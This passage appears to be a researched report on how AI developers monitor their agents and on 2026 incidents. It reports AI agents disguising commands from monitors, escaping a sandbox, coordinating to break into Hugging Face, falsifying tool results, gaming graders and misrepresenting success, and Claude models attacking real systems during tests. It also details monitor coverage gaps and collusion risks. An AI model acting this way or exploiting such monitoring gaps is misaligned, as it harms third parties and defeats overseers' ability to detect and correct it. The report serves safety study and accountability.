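OpenAI found agents disguising commands from monitors, calling other copies of the model to get around restrictions, trying to upload files to the public internet, and writing prompt injections aimed at users. It concluded that its models can be "overly eager to work around restrictions" when pursuing the user's goal, especially if the request inadvertently encourages this. It had seen no real case of sabotage, sandbagging or scheming, and no sign of a motive such as self-preservation.

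Even a complete record can leave an agent's motive unclear. In one session, an automated process sent an agent hundreds of requests for the time. The agent began answering with instructions to delete login keys and ignore the developer's rules. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt at prompt injection. Some readers thought the agent was trying to make the requests stop. The OpenAI researcher who presented the work replied that deleting the keys would probably not have stopped the requests, and that the agent seemed to be repeating material from its training against prompt injection.

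### A model watching a near copy of itself

OpenAI's monitor may be nearly the same model as the agent it reviews. Critics asked why the monitor would report the agent if that model began to scheme.

The OpenAI researcher accepted this concern but gave two reasons for using the strongest models anyway. First, OpenAI runs several monitors over every session, some of them older models. Second, the main misalignment it has seen is an obsession with completing the task, or appearing to. That fault is unlikely to make a monitor protect an agent, because the monitor's own task is to find misconduct, but it might lead the monitor to produce a plausible verdict without reading carefully.

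This reply is convincing for the misconduct OpenAI has found so far, but not for cases where the agent and its monitor share an aim. Older models from the same developer may share that aim too.

Anthropic faces the same problem, although it used the older Claude Opus 4.6 to monitor Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) judged collusion between the company's models unlikely. Its researchers had spent tens of hours reading transcripts that Claude models had scored during training and testing. They chose a substantial minority by methods that didn't depend on the scores. They found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering. The company also ran small tests in which a monitor might have been inclined to overlook misconduct by another copy of itself, and saw nothing concerning.

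Anthropic acknowledged that those last tests were probably not very realistic and that another Claude model had done most of the grading. Three months later, Lynch and colleagues got biased verdicts from Mythos Preview, which shows that the April tests were too weak to rule the problem out.

### How much Anthropic's monitors read

Anthropic uses two monitors. The first reads only what the agent writes, including its reasoning. The second also reads the prompt, which contains the earlier part of the session, and checks anything the first flags. The table gives the share of activity each covered in April.

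| Activity inside Anthropic | What the monitor reads | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Output with reasoning, in the most common harnesses | Output only | 100% |
| Other output with reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Actions in the most common harnesses | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02% |

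These rates cover most internal users. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an account of the company's next report on the security blog ai.rud.is, reports much the same rates for August, although the fuller monitor by then ran on the newer Opus 4.8.

The 25% rate covers more than a quarter of actions, because each check also includes what happened earlier in the session. If an agent does something wrong and then takes ten more actions, and each of the eleven actions has an independent 25% chance of selection, there is about a 96% chance that at least one check will include the misconduct. At the 0.2% rate, the chance is about 2%.

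The monitor must then detect the misconduct, which is harder in a long record. On one difficult benchmark, Anthropic's fuller monitor caught 87% of attacks shown alone and 32% of those in the middle of a very long session. Anthropic considers the 32% figure less representative because the company checks a long session many times as the work proceeds.

In other tests, the fuller monitor flagged every artificial transcript in one set showing dangerous or scheming behaviour, and caught 97% of attempts in SHADE-Arena, where an agent secretly pursues a harmful side task. It flagged only five of seven real internal sessions that staff had selected for recklessness or security risk. Seven sessions are too few to establish a rate, but the two misses are a reason not to assume that results on artificial attacks carry over to real ones.

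The output-only monitor flagged 72% of machine-written samples of misaligned reasoning. In many of the samples it missed, the agent had considered a bad action and then rejected it. Missing these does no immediate harm, but Anthropic wanted to catch them as early warnings.

A researcher from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, also spent three weeks stress-testing the system and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them.

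### From a flag to a human reviewer

The fuller monitor flags about 1% of internal traffic, far more than people could read. A second stage removes about 95% of those flags and summarises the most concerning cases. Researchers then read roughly 50 sessions a week from the whole system.

Anthropic tested this stage by adding five transcripts from an internal exercise to a day's traffic, and four reached the researchers. Because the sample was so small, the true share of such transcripts that get through could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Anthropic did not run an equivalent test for the output-only monitor. It also regularly changes the filters without measuring how many real cases they remove.

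Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a reviewer through the system, probably because the second filtering stage favours signs of catastrophic risk over ordinary damage. This filtering saves reviewers' time, but the developer may not learn about accidents like those that Replit's and PocketOS's customers suffered.

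The system also alerted researchers to several of Mythos Preview's most dangerous actions, and to some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected. In a separate exercise, Anthropic trained a model to put flaws into code, but only under conditions that a pre-release audit was unlikely to reproduce. The monitoring caught the problem, which the audit had missed. This is good evidence for monitoring agents even after they have passed their tests, since tests can't include every situation an agent will meet.

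### Whether rare misconduct would come to light

By Anthropic's count, Mythos Preview was dishonest about working around an obstacle, or tried to make its actions harder to notice, in less than 0.0002% of its outputs. Transluce, a research organisation, found much higher rates in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, its study of 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2% of sessions had severe cases of monitor evasion, and about another 2% had severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success. In some sessions, agents added code to a project's main version without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it.

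Anthropic's rate is per output and Transluce's figures are per session, which can contain many outputs. If each session had 100 outputs, Anthropic's rate would correspond to at most 0.02% of sessions, still about a hundredth of either Transluce figure. This can't show that Anthropic's agents behave a hundred times better, because the two studies covered different agents and defined misconduct differently, and Anthropic's count includes only what its system detected.

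Anthropic also expects that a model willing to attack the company would usually do so more than once, giving the monitors several chances to catch it. Suppose a model has *n* good opportunities and attacks with the same independent probability at each. The chance of exactly one attack is highest when that probability is 1/*n*, and even then it is only about 37% for large *n*. Otherwise, the model attacks either never or at least twice.

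That 63% is less reassuring than it sounds, because more than half of it consists of cases with no attack. Repetition would help expose a model that attacks often, but with a model that attacks this rarely, the monitors would have only one chance to catch it in about 58% of the cases with any attack.

Anthropic also relies partly on secrecy. It knows of gaps in its monitoring and simple ways to disable it, and it removed the details from the public report to keep them out of future training data. When asked to guess the system's main weaknesses, Mythos Preview didn't name them. Secrecy will offer less protection if later models become better at working out how Anthropic monitors them.

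A similar worry arose when OpenAI published its coverage figures. The researcher replied that encouraging other companies to monitor their agents seemed more important than keeping such figures secret.

### Agents outside the monitoring

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes an accident involving unmonitored agents. According to ai.rud.is, an employee whose AI use Anthropic was not logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started more agents with their permission checks switched off. One of those agents deleted a large number of computing jobs, and Anthropic discovered the agents only because of the damage.

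Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. Because of this gap in monitoring, the company got no early warning and lacks most of the evidence about what went wrong. Anthropic has since added blocking controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from running without permission checks.

In another failure from the same report, the classifiers that block dangerous biological content were off from May 2025 to April 2026 for contractors who give feedback on Claude's answers. The same setting turned off both the classifiers and the record of their flags, so reviewers had no flags to review. Anthropic later checked the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

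In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz questioned whether Anthropic would notice serious trouble among its agents, pointing out that the company had missed unauthorised actions in its own evaluations until events at OpenAI prompted a review. Because the monitoring of staff agents mostly did not cover evaluations, this is weak evidence about how well the monitors work where they run, but much better evidence that a company can misjudge where it needs them.

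Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) acknowledges that the earlier work had missed evaluations. The company said it had extended its offline monitoring to most other internal work by its most advanced agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection, the problem that led to the deleted jobs.

### What outsiders would need to know

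A 2026 study from a fellowship at GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, found published information about this kind of monitoring only from OpenAI and Anthropic. It concluded that outsiders could not judge how effective either company's monitoring was overall.

OpenAI had reported that its monitor flagged every case that employees had reported independently. That is a low bar if employees notice only obvious misconduct. Anthropic had reported how often its monitors flagged artificial attacks, but a flag is useful only if later filters let it through to a person. The study asked companies to publish four figures:

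- the share of AI output that monitors read, for each type of internal use
- the share of artificial attacks that reach a human reviewer
- the share of those attacks that the reviewer escalates
- the delay between an attack and its detection

Multiplying the first three gives the share of attacks the company responds to. If monitors covered 90% of sessions and passed 80% of the attacks in them to reviewers, who escalated 90% of those, the company would respond to about 65% of attacks. A high score at one stage is therefore weak evidence of how well the whole system works. The delay then determines whether the response comes in time to limit the damage.

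The study also recommended that companies make artificial attacks resemble plausible real ones, because the figures would otherwise mean little. Critics raised this point about OpenAI's monitor and asked how it would perform against attacks meant to evade it. The OpenAI researcher replied that a model would first have to plan such an attack, and that the monitor should see this planning in the model's reasoning as long as the reasoning stays informative. The researcher also said that testing the monitor against stronger attacks was now a high priority.

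The published figures only partly meet these requests. OpenAI's 99.9% figure gives the coverage for coding agents. Anthropic's sampling rates don't give a total share, because that also depends on how much work falls into each category. Anthropic tested whether attacks reach reviewers, but with only five transcripts. It also said in April that it had not evaluated how well its investigations handle the cases reviewers find.

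### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could check these figures without the companies having to publish every weakness. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is not enough, because much of the risk depends on the controls around it, including whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the work itself, but the unmonitored agents at Anthropic support its case, since no test of the finished model would have revealed that they were unmonitored.

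METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning. The terms of such work can restrict what evaluators publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post about the evaluation.

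Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced broader access for METR staff, who would see much of what an employee sees, and said METR would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment and office space. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto the evaluators' conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

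METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and disclose which of them rested on redacted evidence. Readers therefore know where the evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of it.

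OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Apollo's assignment bears most directly on internal monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, examining whether models try to undermine their own oversight during internal use and whether a monitor could detect the relevant reasoning. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on several earlier studies, including the anti-scheming training, so it knows the systems well but is not a complete outsider. It secured the right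 to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower assignment, a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. That review would not show how well OpenAI monitors agents in use.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. Safety researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) considered the programme far more restrictive than that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the programme fell short of the promise, but welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily.

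## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026

The monitoring that OpenAI described in March 2026 covered its employees' coding agents but not its security tests. In July, agents taking one of those tests left their sandbox, cooperated through an unapproved channel, and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models and data. The alert that led OpenAI to discover the break-in came eight days after it began. Staff had seen signs of trouble three times earlier, and OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded similar conduct.

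### The test and its safeguards

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. Each task gives the agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, the instructions limited agents to the intended weakness and included a warning that any other approach would fail.

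From July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with enough budget to run for days. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. But all the agents got software packages from one internal service that could reach the internet. If that service failed, agents could escape their sandboxes and reach each other.

About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to persist at long tasks and to collaborate with other agents. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers use. Both models ran without the company's cybersecurity classifiers, production system prompts or auto-review.

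OpenAI reports that the classifiers would have flagged the high-risk answers in ExploitGym as unsafe, so leaving them on would probably have blocked much of what the test was supposed to measure. With the classifiers off, OpenAI depended mainly on the sandbox to contain the agents.

The sandbox failed because the package service had flaws that neither OpenAI nor the service's developer knew about. Agents used the service to reach the internet and set up a shared message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between July 11 and 13, they ran their own code on 41 of the platform's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data. They also misused an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and a user account at another organisation. OpenAI found no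 effect on its own customers' data.

### What training had encouraged

After the incident, OpenAI searched millions of records from past training and testing for similar behaviour. It found that agents had already learned to cheat in training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. Its reasoning briefly mentioned a possible "grading integrity issue" before concluding that the agent only needed to solve the task. Another agent was also rewarded after it took control of parts of its environment to change a date that its tools did not let it set.

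Each such reward makes the behaviour more likely to recur. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed infrastructure outside their tasks. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the unauthorised messaging grew out of training in which agents learned to cooperate through an approved tool. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) suggests that rewarding the probing "may have contributed" to the model's conduct in the test. OpenAI would have to train a comparable model without those rewards to establish that it did.

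Task difficulty also mattered. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness, though a task that no model has solved may still be possible. Some agents concluded that their target could not be exploited this way. They could have reported this and stopped, but OpenAI's models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task.

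OpenAI had wanted its agents to be persistent, because long and complex work requires it. In this test, it gave some agents far more reasoning time than its customers can buy. The more an agent reasoned, the more likely it was to find and use the message board. This could be partly because an agent that runs for longer has more chances to come across the board. But agents also turned to more forbidden methods as they went on.

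The agents could have passed without attacking Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how an agent had obtained a flag, so submitting the flag would have been enough for a perfect score. But the agents had read the published description of ExploitGym, which led them to believe that a grader would check this, and hundreds of them spent days trying to fool it. Metagaming, the habit of reasoning about graders that OpenAI had studied in o3, led in this case to a real break-in.

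METR looked for motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Motive | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the grader or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
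| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

An AI model did the sorting and the researchers did not check it closely, so small differences in the table mean little. When the model chose one main motive for each agent, it chose the grader for about 60% of them and solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on the search for solutions. This difference affects what a developer should fix, because a model that has learned not to look up answers may still try to find out how it will be graded.

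### Agents that knew the limits

Many agents recognised that the attack was unauthorised. One noted that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server, not on Hugging Face. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Knowing the rule was not enough to make these agents follow it, as in the anti-scheming study, where some models cited the ban on lying and lied anyway.

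Pressure from other agents weakened the limits further. One agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's system but paused because it had no permission to harm real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued, although no agent had the authority to give it. The failure resembles prompt injection, except that no outside attacker wrote the text.

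Other agents refused to take part. One saw that agents on the board were breaking into Hugging Face's servers and called this "clearly unethical". Some took part but limited what they would do. An agent with the power to delete or restart Hugging Face's servers chose not to, although it kept using stolen credentials. Another proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but dropped the idea after a fellow agent vetoed it as social engineering. So some trained-in limits continued to work even among agents that were ignoring other limits.

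METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part in it. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents in the test, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of them. But many of the others never found the board or had tasks they could solve, so the lower figure doesn't show that they would have refused to attack.

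No agent alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it but did not look for one.

GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement makes it harder to blame everything on an unusual research model. Sol agents ran code on a Hugging Face server and copied some private data into a public dataset. Sol may still have been somewhat more restrained. It accounted for about 10% of the agents in the larger set of transcripts METR received, all of which had some contact with the board, but only about 5% of the attackers. Differences in tasks or running time could also explain the gap.

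### The missed warnings

In late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an earlier message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. These agents had started leaving each other notes about missing files during training. The leaders who handled the later security incident did not know about the board or understand why it mattered. OpenAI has since acknowledged weaknesses in how it escalated such warnings.

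On June 27, a security tool alerted staff to suspicious network activity. Responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym agents using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Detection and diagnosis had both worked, so better monitoring alone would not have fixed this failure. OpenAI's report does not explain the advice. One possible reason is that signs of hacking look normal in a hacking test.

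The agents had gained administrator access to the package service the day before and kept control of it until July 4, when their heavy use crashed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts the May observation and the June alert among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

The crash set off another alert on July 5. This time the responders found the compromise, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They blocked the flaw they had found, built a new copy of the service and reported the flaw to its developer. These steps were a reasonable response to a security flaw, but they did not address why the agents had exploited it. OpenAI restarted its security tests on July 7.

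Rebuilding the service erased the old messages but did not change the research model, which had trained while an unapproved message board and internet access were available. The model still tended to look for such opportunities, and by July 8 agents had reached the internet through a different flaw and created a new board.

OpenAI received no alert during the attack. Its chain-of-thought monitors ran on many of its most advanced training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. Hugging Face cut the agents off on July 13 and announced a security incident on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

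Most of the agents had already stopped by the time Hugging Face cut them off. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of them stopped at the same time, including the most important coordinators. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs but does not know which one, so the attack's largest interruption may have been an accident.

On July 19, a security alert finally led OpenAI to stop the test. The agents had begun targeting OpenAI's own systems, and at 12:03 UTC the company's monitoring tool flagged unusual use of the package service's credentials. By 14:43, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert.

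When the alert came, no one at OpenAI knew of any link to Hugging Face. On July 20, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies matched them to the break-in. OpenAI then began wider containment and announced its involvement on July 21. OpenAI found the connection by investigating a separate attack on its own network. Hugging Face's investigators might have found it themselves, since their evidence also included one of OpenAI's server names.

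### Whether the missing safeguards would have worked

OpenAI later tested three of the safeguards that had been missing. The results are encouraging, but OpenAI ran all the tests itself, after it knew what had happened.

OpenAI first built a new test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its ExploitGym task. The rate was more than 100 times lower with a production harness and system prompt than with the simpler prompts used for research models. The sternest prompt tested by Kouremetis and colleagues reduced cheating only about fourfold, although the two studies measured different behaviour.

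OpenAI describes these as preliminary experiments and says the rate "can" fall this far, which may mean it did not always fall that far. Its technical report calls the harness ChatGPT's in one place and Codex's in another, and gives neither the underlying rates nor the number of runs. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI also did not disclose the exact prompt the agents received. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which change in the instructions made the difference, or how much the harness contributed.

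Even a 100-fold reduction, which would have left about seven of the 700 attackers, might not have been enough. In July, a single agent found working Hugging Face credentials and later a way to obtain private data from the platform, and hundreds of others followed within hours. When agents can share what they find, the number that misbehave independently matters less than whether any of them succeeds. Still, seven agents would have made fewer discoveries and had fewer others to share them with, so the attack could easily have failed.

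OpenAI also ran auto-review, its check on agents' riskier actions, on a set of records from the incident. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record, so the agents would have faced many more obstacles. But it would have missed some of these actions, and the agents were unusually persistent. Because the test used past records, it also doesn't show how the agents would have reacted to being blocked.

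OpenAI's strongest claim is that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been early enough to prevent the breach if someone had stopped the test.

OpenAI had improved this monitor's recall for exactly the kinds of behaviour found in the incident, and catching a known case is much easier than catching a new one. OpenAI also has not published how many harmless runs the monitor would flag. This matters in security tests, where agents attack software as part of the assignment. If most alerts from such tests were false, staff might again let a run continue.

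The agents also made monitoring easier by planning their deception of the grader openly in their chains of thought, with no apparent effort to disguise it. METR is not sure why. One possible explanation is that OpenAI avoids training on the chain of thought, so the models had no reason to expect a grader to read it. A model that learned to write less, or to write misleadingly, would give the same monitor less useful evidence.

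### The outside investigation

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They worked from over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning.

They found that the agents were highly organised. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents were using the board. Some acted as coordinators and assigned work to others. Agents near the end of their budgets sometimes agreed to risk failing their own tasks so that the rest could learn about the grader. Several projects made progress that METR thinks even an agent with much more time would probably not have made alone, so tests of single agents would not reveal what agents can do together.

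Agents also falsified tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. All the cases METR found were small, obvious trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic grader, not people. Some agents also tried to rewrite earlier parts of their records, but METR saw none succeed.

OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read, but METR found false results in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. Both statements can be true only if the monitors read different records or OpenAI did not count these cases. A monitor that reads falsified results could reach the wrong conclusion. In the cases METR examined, however, the transcript still showed the agent preparing the falsification, so a careful monitor could have detected it.

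OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry, which covered June 26 to July 13 and so left out the May warnings and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also agreed not to assess how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked, or how well OpenAI responded. Their findings therefore neither support nor contradict OpenAI's claims about what its monitor and auto-review would have caught.

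The investigators also had more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Sol made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. METR found no sign that Sol had lied but could not rule it out. Lynch and colleagues had found a similar weakness when they used models to judge other models.

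OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report and limited it to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR stated that the company had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It acknowledged that it had considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It said this had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

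One critic argued online that an inquiry on such terms was not truly independent, because the investigators' future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The critic blamed OpenAI's conditions and praised the researchers' work. The objection is fair, but it applies more to what the inquiry asked than to what it found. METR published findings that fit poorly with OpenAI's account, including the falsified results. The first transcripts OpenAI provided covered only about 30% of the relevant activity, but METR asked for better evidence, and the final set covered over 90%.

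Public authorities may be able to ask questions that METR could not. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the incident and that other states had asked the company to preserve documents.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then later resumed them one type of work at a time. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) also reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of August. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had separately found signs that Astra, a model then in development, might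 have critical cybersecurity capabilities.

The new sandboxes isolate risky code more strictly, and OpenAI removed the package service from the environment where the agents had used it. The company is also adding tripwires to detect intruders and using its own models to search continually for weaknesses. The assumption that one shared service would stay secure proved wrong in July, so OpenAI now designs the environment expecting that any single part may fail.

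OpenAI now requires monitoring for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For Astra, it also requires monitoring for all other use with tools. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. The requirement closes the gap that left the July agents unmonitored, and monitoring no longer depends on staff judging in advance which tests are dangerous.

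OpenAI is also changing its training. It is expanding its use of graders that look at how a model completed a task, and it rewards models for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping. It also trains agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

Rewarding an agent for stopping is a direct response to the problem of impossible tasks. Grading its methods is less certain to help. The July agents believed that a grader would check their methods, and many responded by trying to falsify the evidence. A real check could also lead agents to falsify evidence, unless it catches them doing so. OpenAI has not yet shown how well the new training works.

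OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on which signs staff must escalate, who must respond and who can stop a run. For the most serious alerts, it now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

This reverses the default that allowed the June run to continue. On June 27, responders had confirmed that the activity was real, which would be a reason to stop under the new rule. On July 19, a team following the rule would have paused the test by about 12:35, two hours before the agents read the stored secrets, if the alert had counted as serious enough. The attack on Hugging Face would also have left enough time to act, since the agents took over 11 hours to get from first stealing data from its servers to running their own code there.

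The rule still relies on someone answering the page and being willing to halt expensive research. OpenAI is working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

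## Claude's unauthorised actions in Anthropic's tests, January to October 2026

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched the records of its own security tests and found four cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. A mistake had left the test environment open to the internet, so the models did not need to escape a sandbox. Anthropic first blamed the intrusions mainly on that mistake, but six weeks later it concluded that the models' training had also failed. In October it disclosed milder misconduct during ordinary tasks such as filling in web forms.

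### The search and the four intrusions

Anthropic began its review on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. It examined 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes three intrusions involving six of those runs. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by then, and neither had noticed anything.

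Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. This figure doesn't measure how often Claude attacks a real system within its reach, because in many of the other runs Claude may have had no working connection or no reason to look for one.

The review also missed a case because the AI agent Anthropic had used to search for the relevant records overlooked a batch of tests that also had internet access. Staff found the batch in August while gathering records for METR, and it contained a fourth intrusion, dating from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found the same four intrusions and nothing else as serious. It relied on a Claude model's judgements of other Claude models, and Lynch and colleagues had found that such judgements could be biased.

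All four intrusions happened in tests built by Irregular, an outside company that supplies some of Anthropic's security evaluations. Claude's task in each test was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden string. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open without either knowing. The prompts set no limits on where Claude could look.

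Like OpenAI's agents, the models ran without production safeguards, so once they reached the internet, their safety training was almost the only safeguard left.

| Model | Runs | What it did | How it described the target | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | 1 | Took control of a third party's machine and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise | It used up its budget |
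| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name, copied user records and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published malicious software on PyPI, a public library of Python programs, then entered a security company's database | Simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | It stopped by itself |

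The endings in the table for Opus 4.7 describe the run that Anthropic studied most closely.

### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Because the prompt described the models as offline, it was arguably reasonable for them to take real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models, the internal research model, had stopped once it identified its target as real.

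On September 9, Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation. It said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed when the only evidence was what Claude had written. Its researchers had also replayed the internal research model's run from the moment the model recognised a real company. The model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays, so its decision to do so in the original run may have been lucky.

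The Next Web argued in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* that the problem lay in the supply chain for evaluations, since one supplier had built all four tests. That explains how the models reached real systems, but not why they attacked them. In the UK AI Security Institute's own tests, which deliberately allowed open internet access, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

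The remedy depends on whether the models made an honest mistake. If they did, better information should correct it, and Anthropic's researchers could test this by replaying parts of each run with the information changed.

### Biased reasoning

Anthropic named two faults. The first, biased reasoning, means interpreting evidence selectively so as to justify what the model is already doing.

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software would be a real attack if the internet was real, and therefore "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was probably simulated and never seriously reconsidered. When security companies' automatic scanners installed its software, it assumed they were a scripted part of the exercise.

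The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its tool calls one at a time, without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of these results probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly read the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. The gap was smaller for the internal research model, which spent some time testing whether its internet was real. Fresh copies read 66% of its evidence as real, compared with 31% in the original run.

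Some of this gap has an innocent explanation. The copies were answering a direct question, whereas Mythos 5 often made no comment either way. Mythos 5 had also read a prompt saying it was offline, so it had a fair reason to doubt what it saw.

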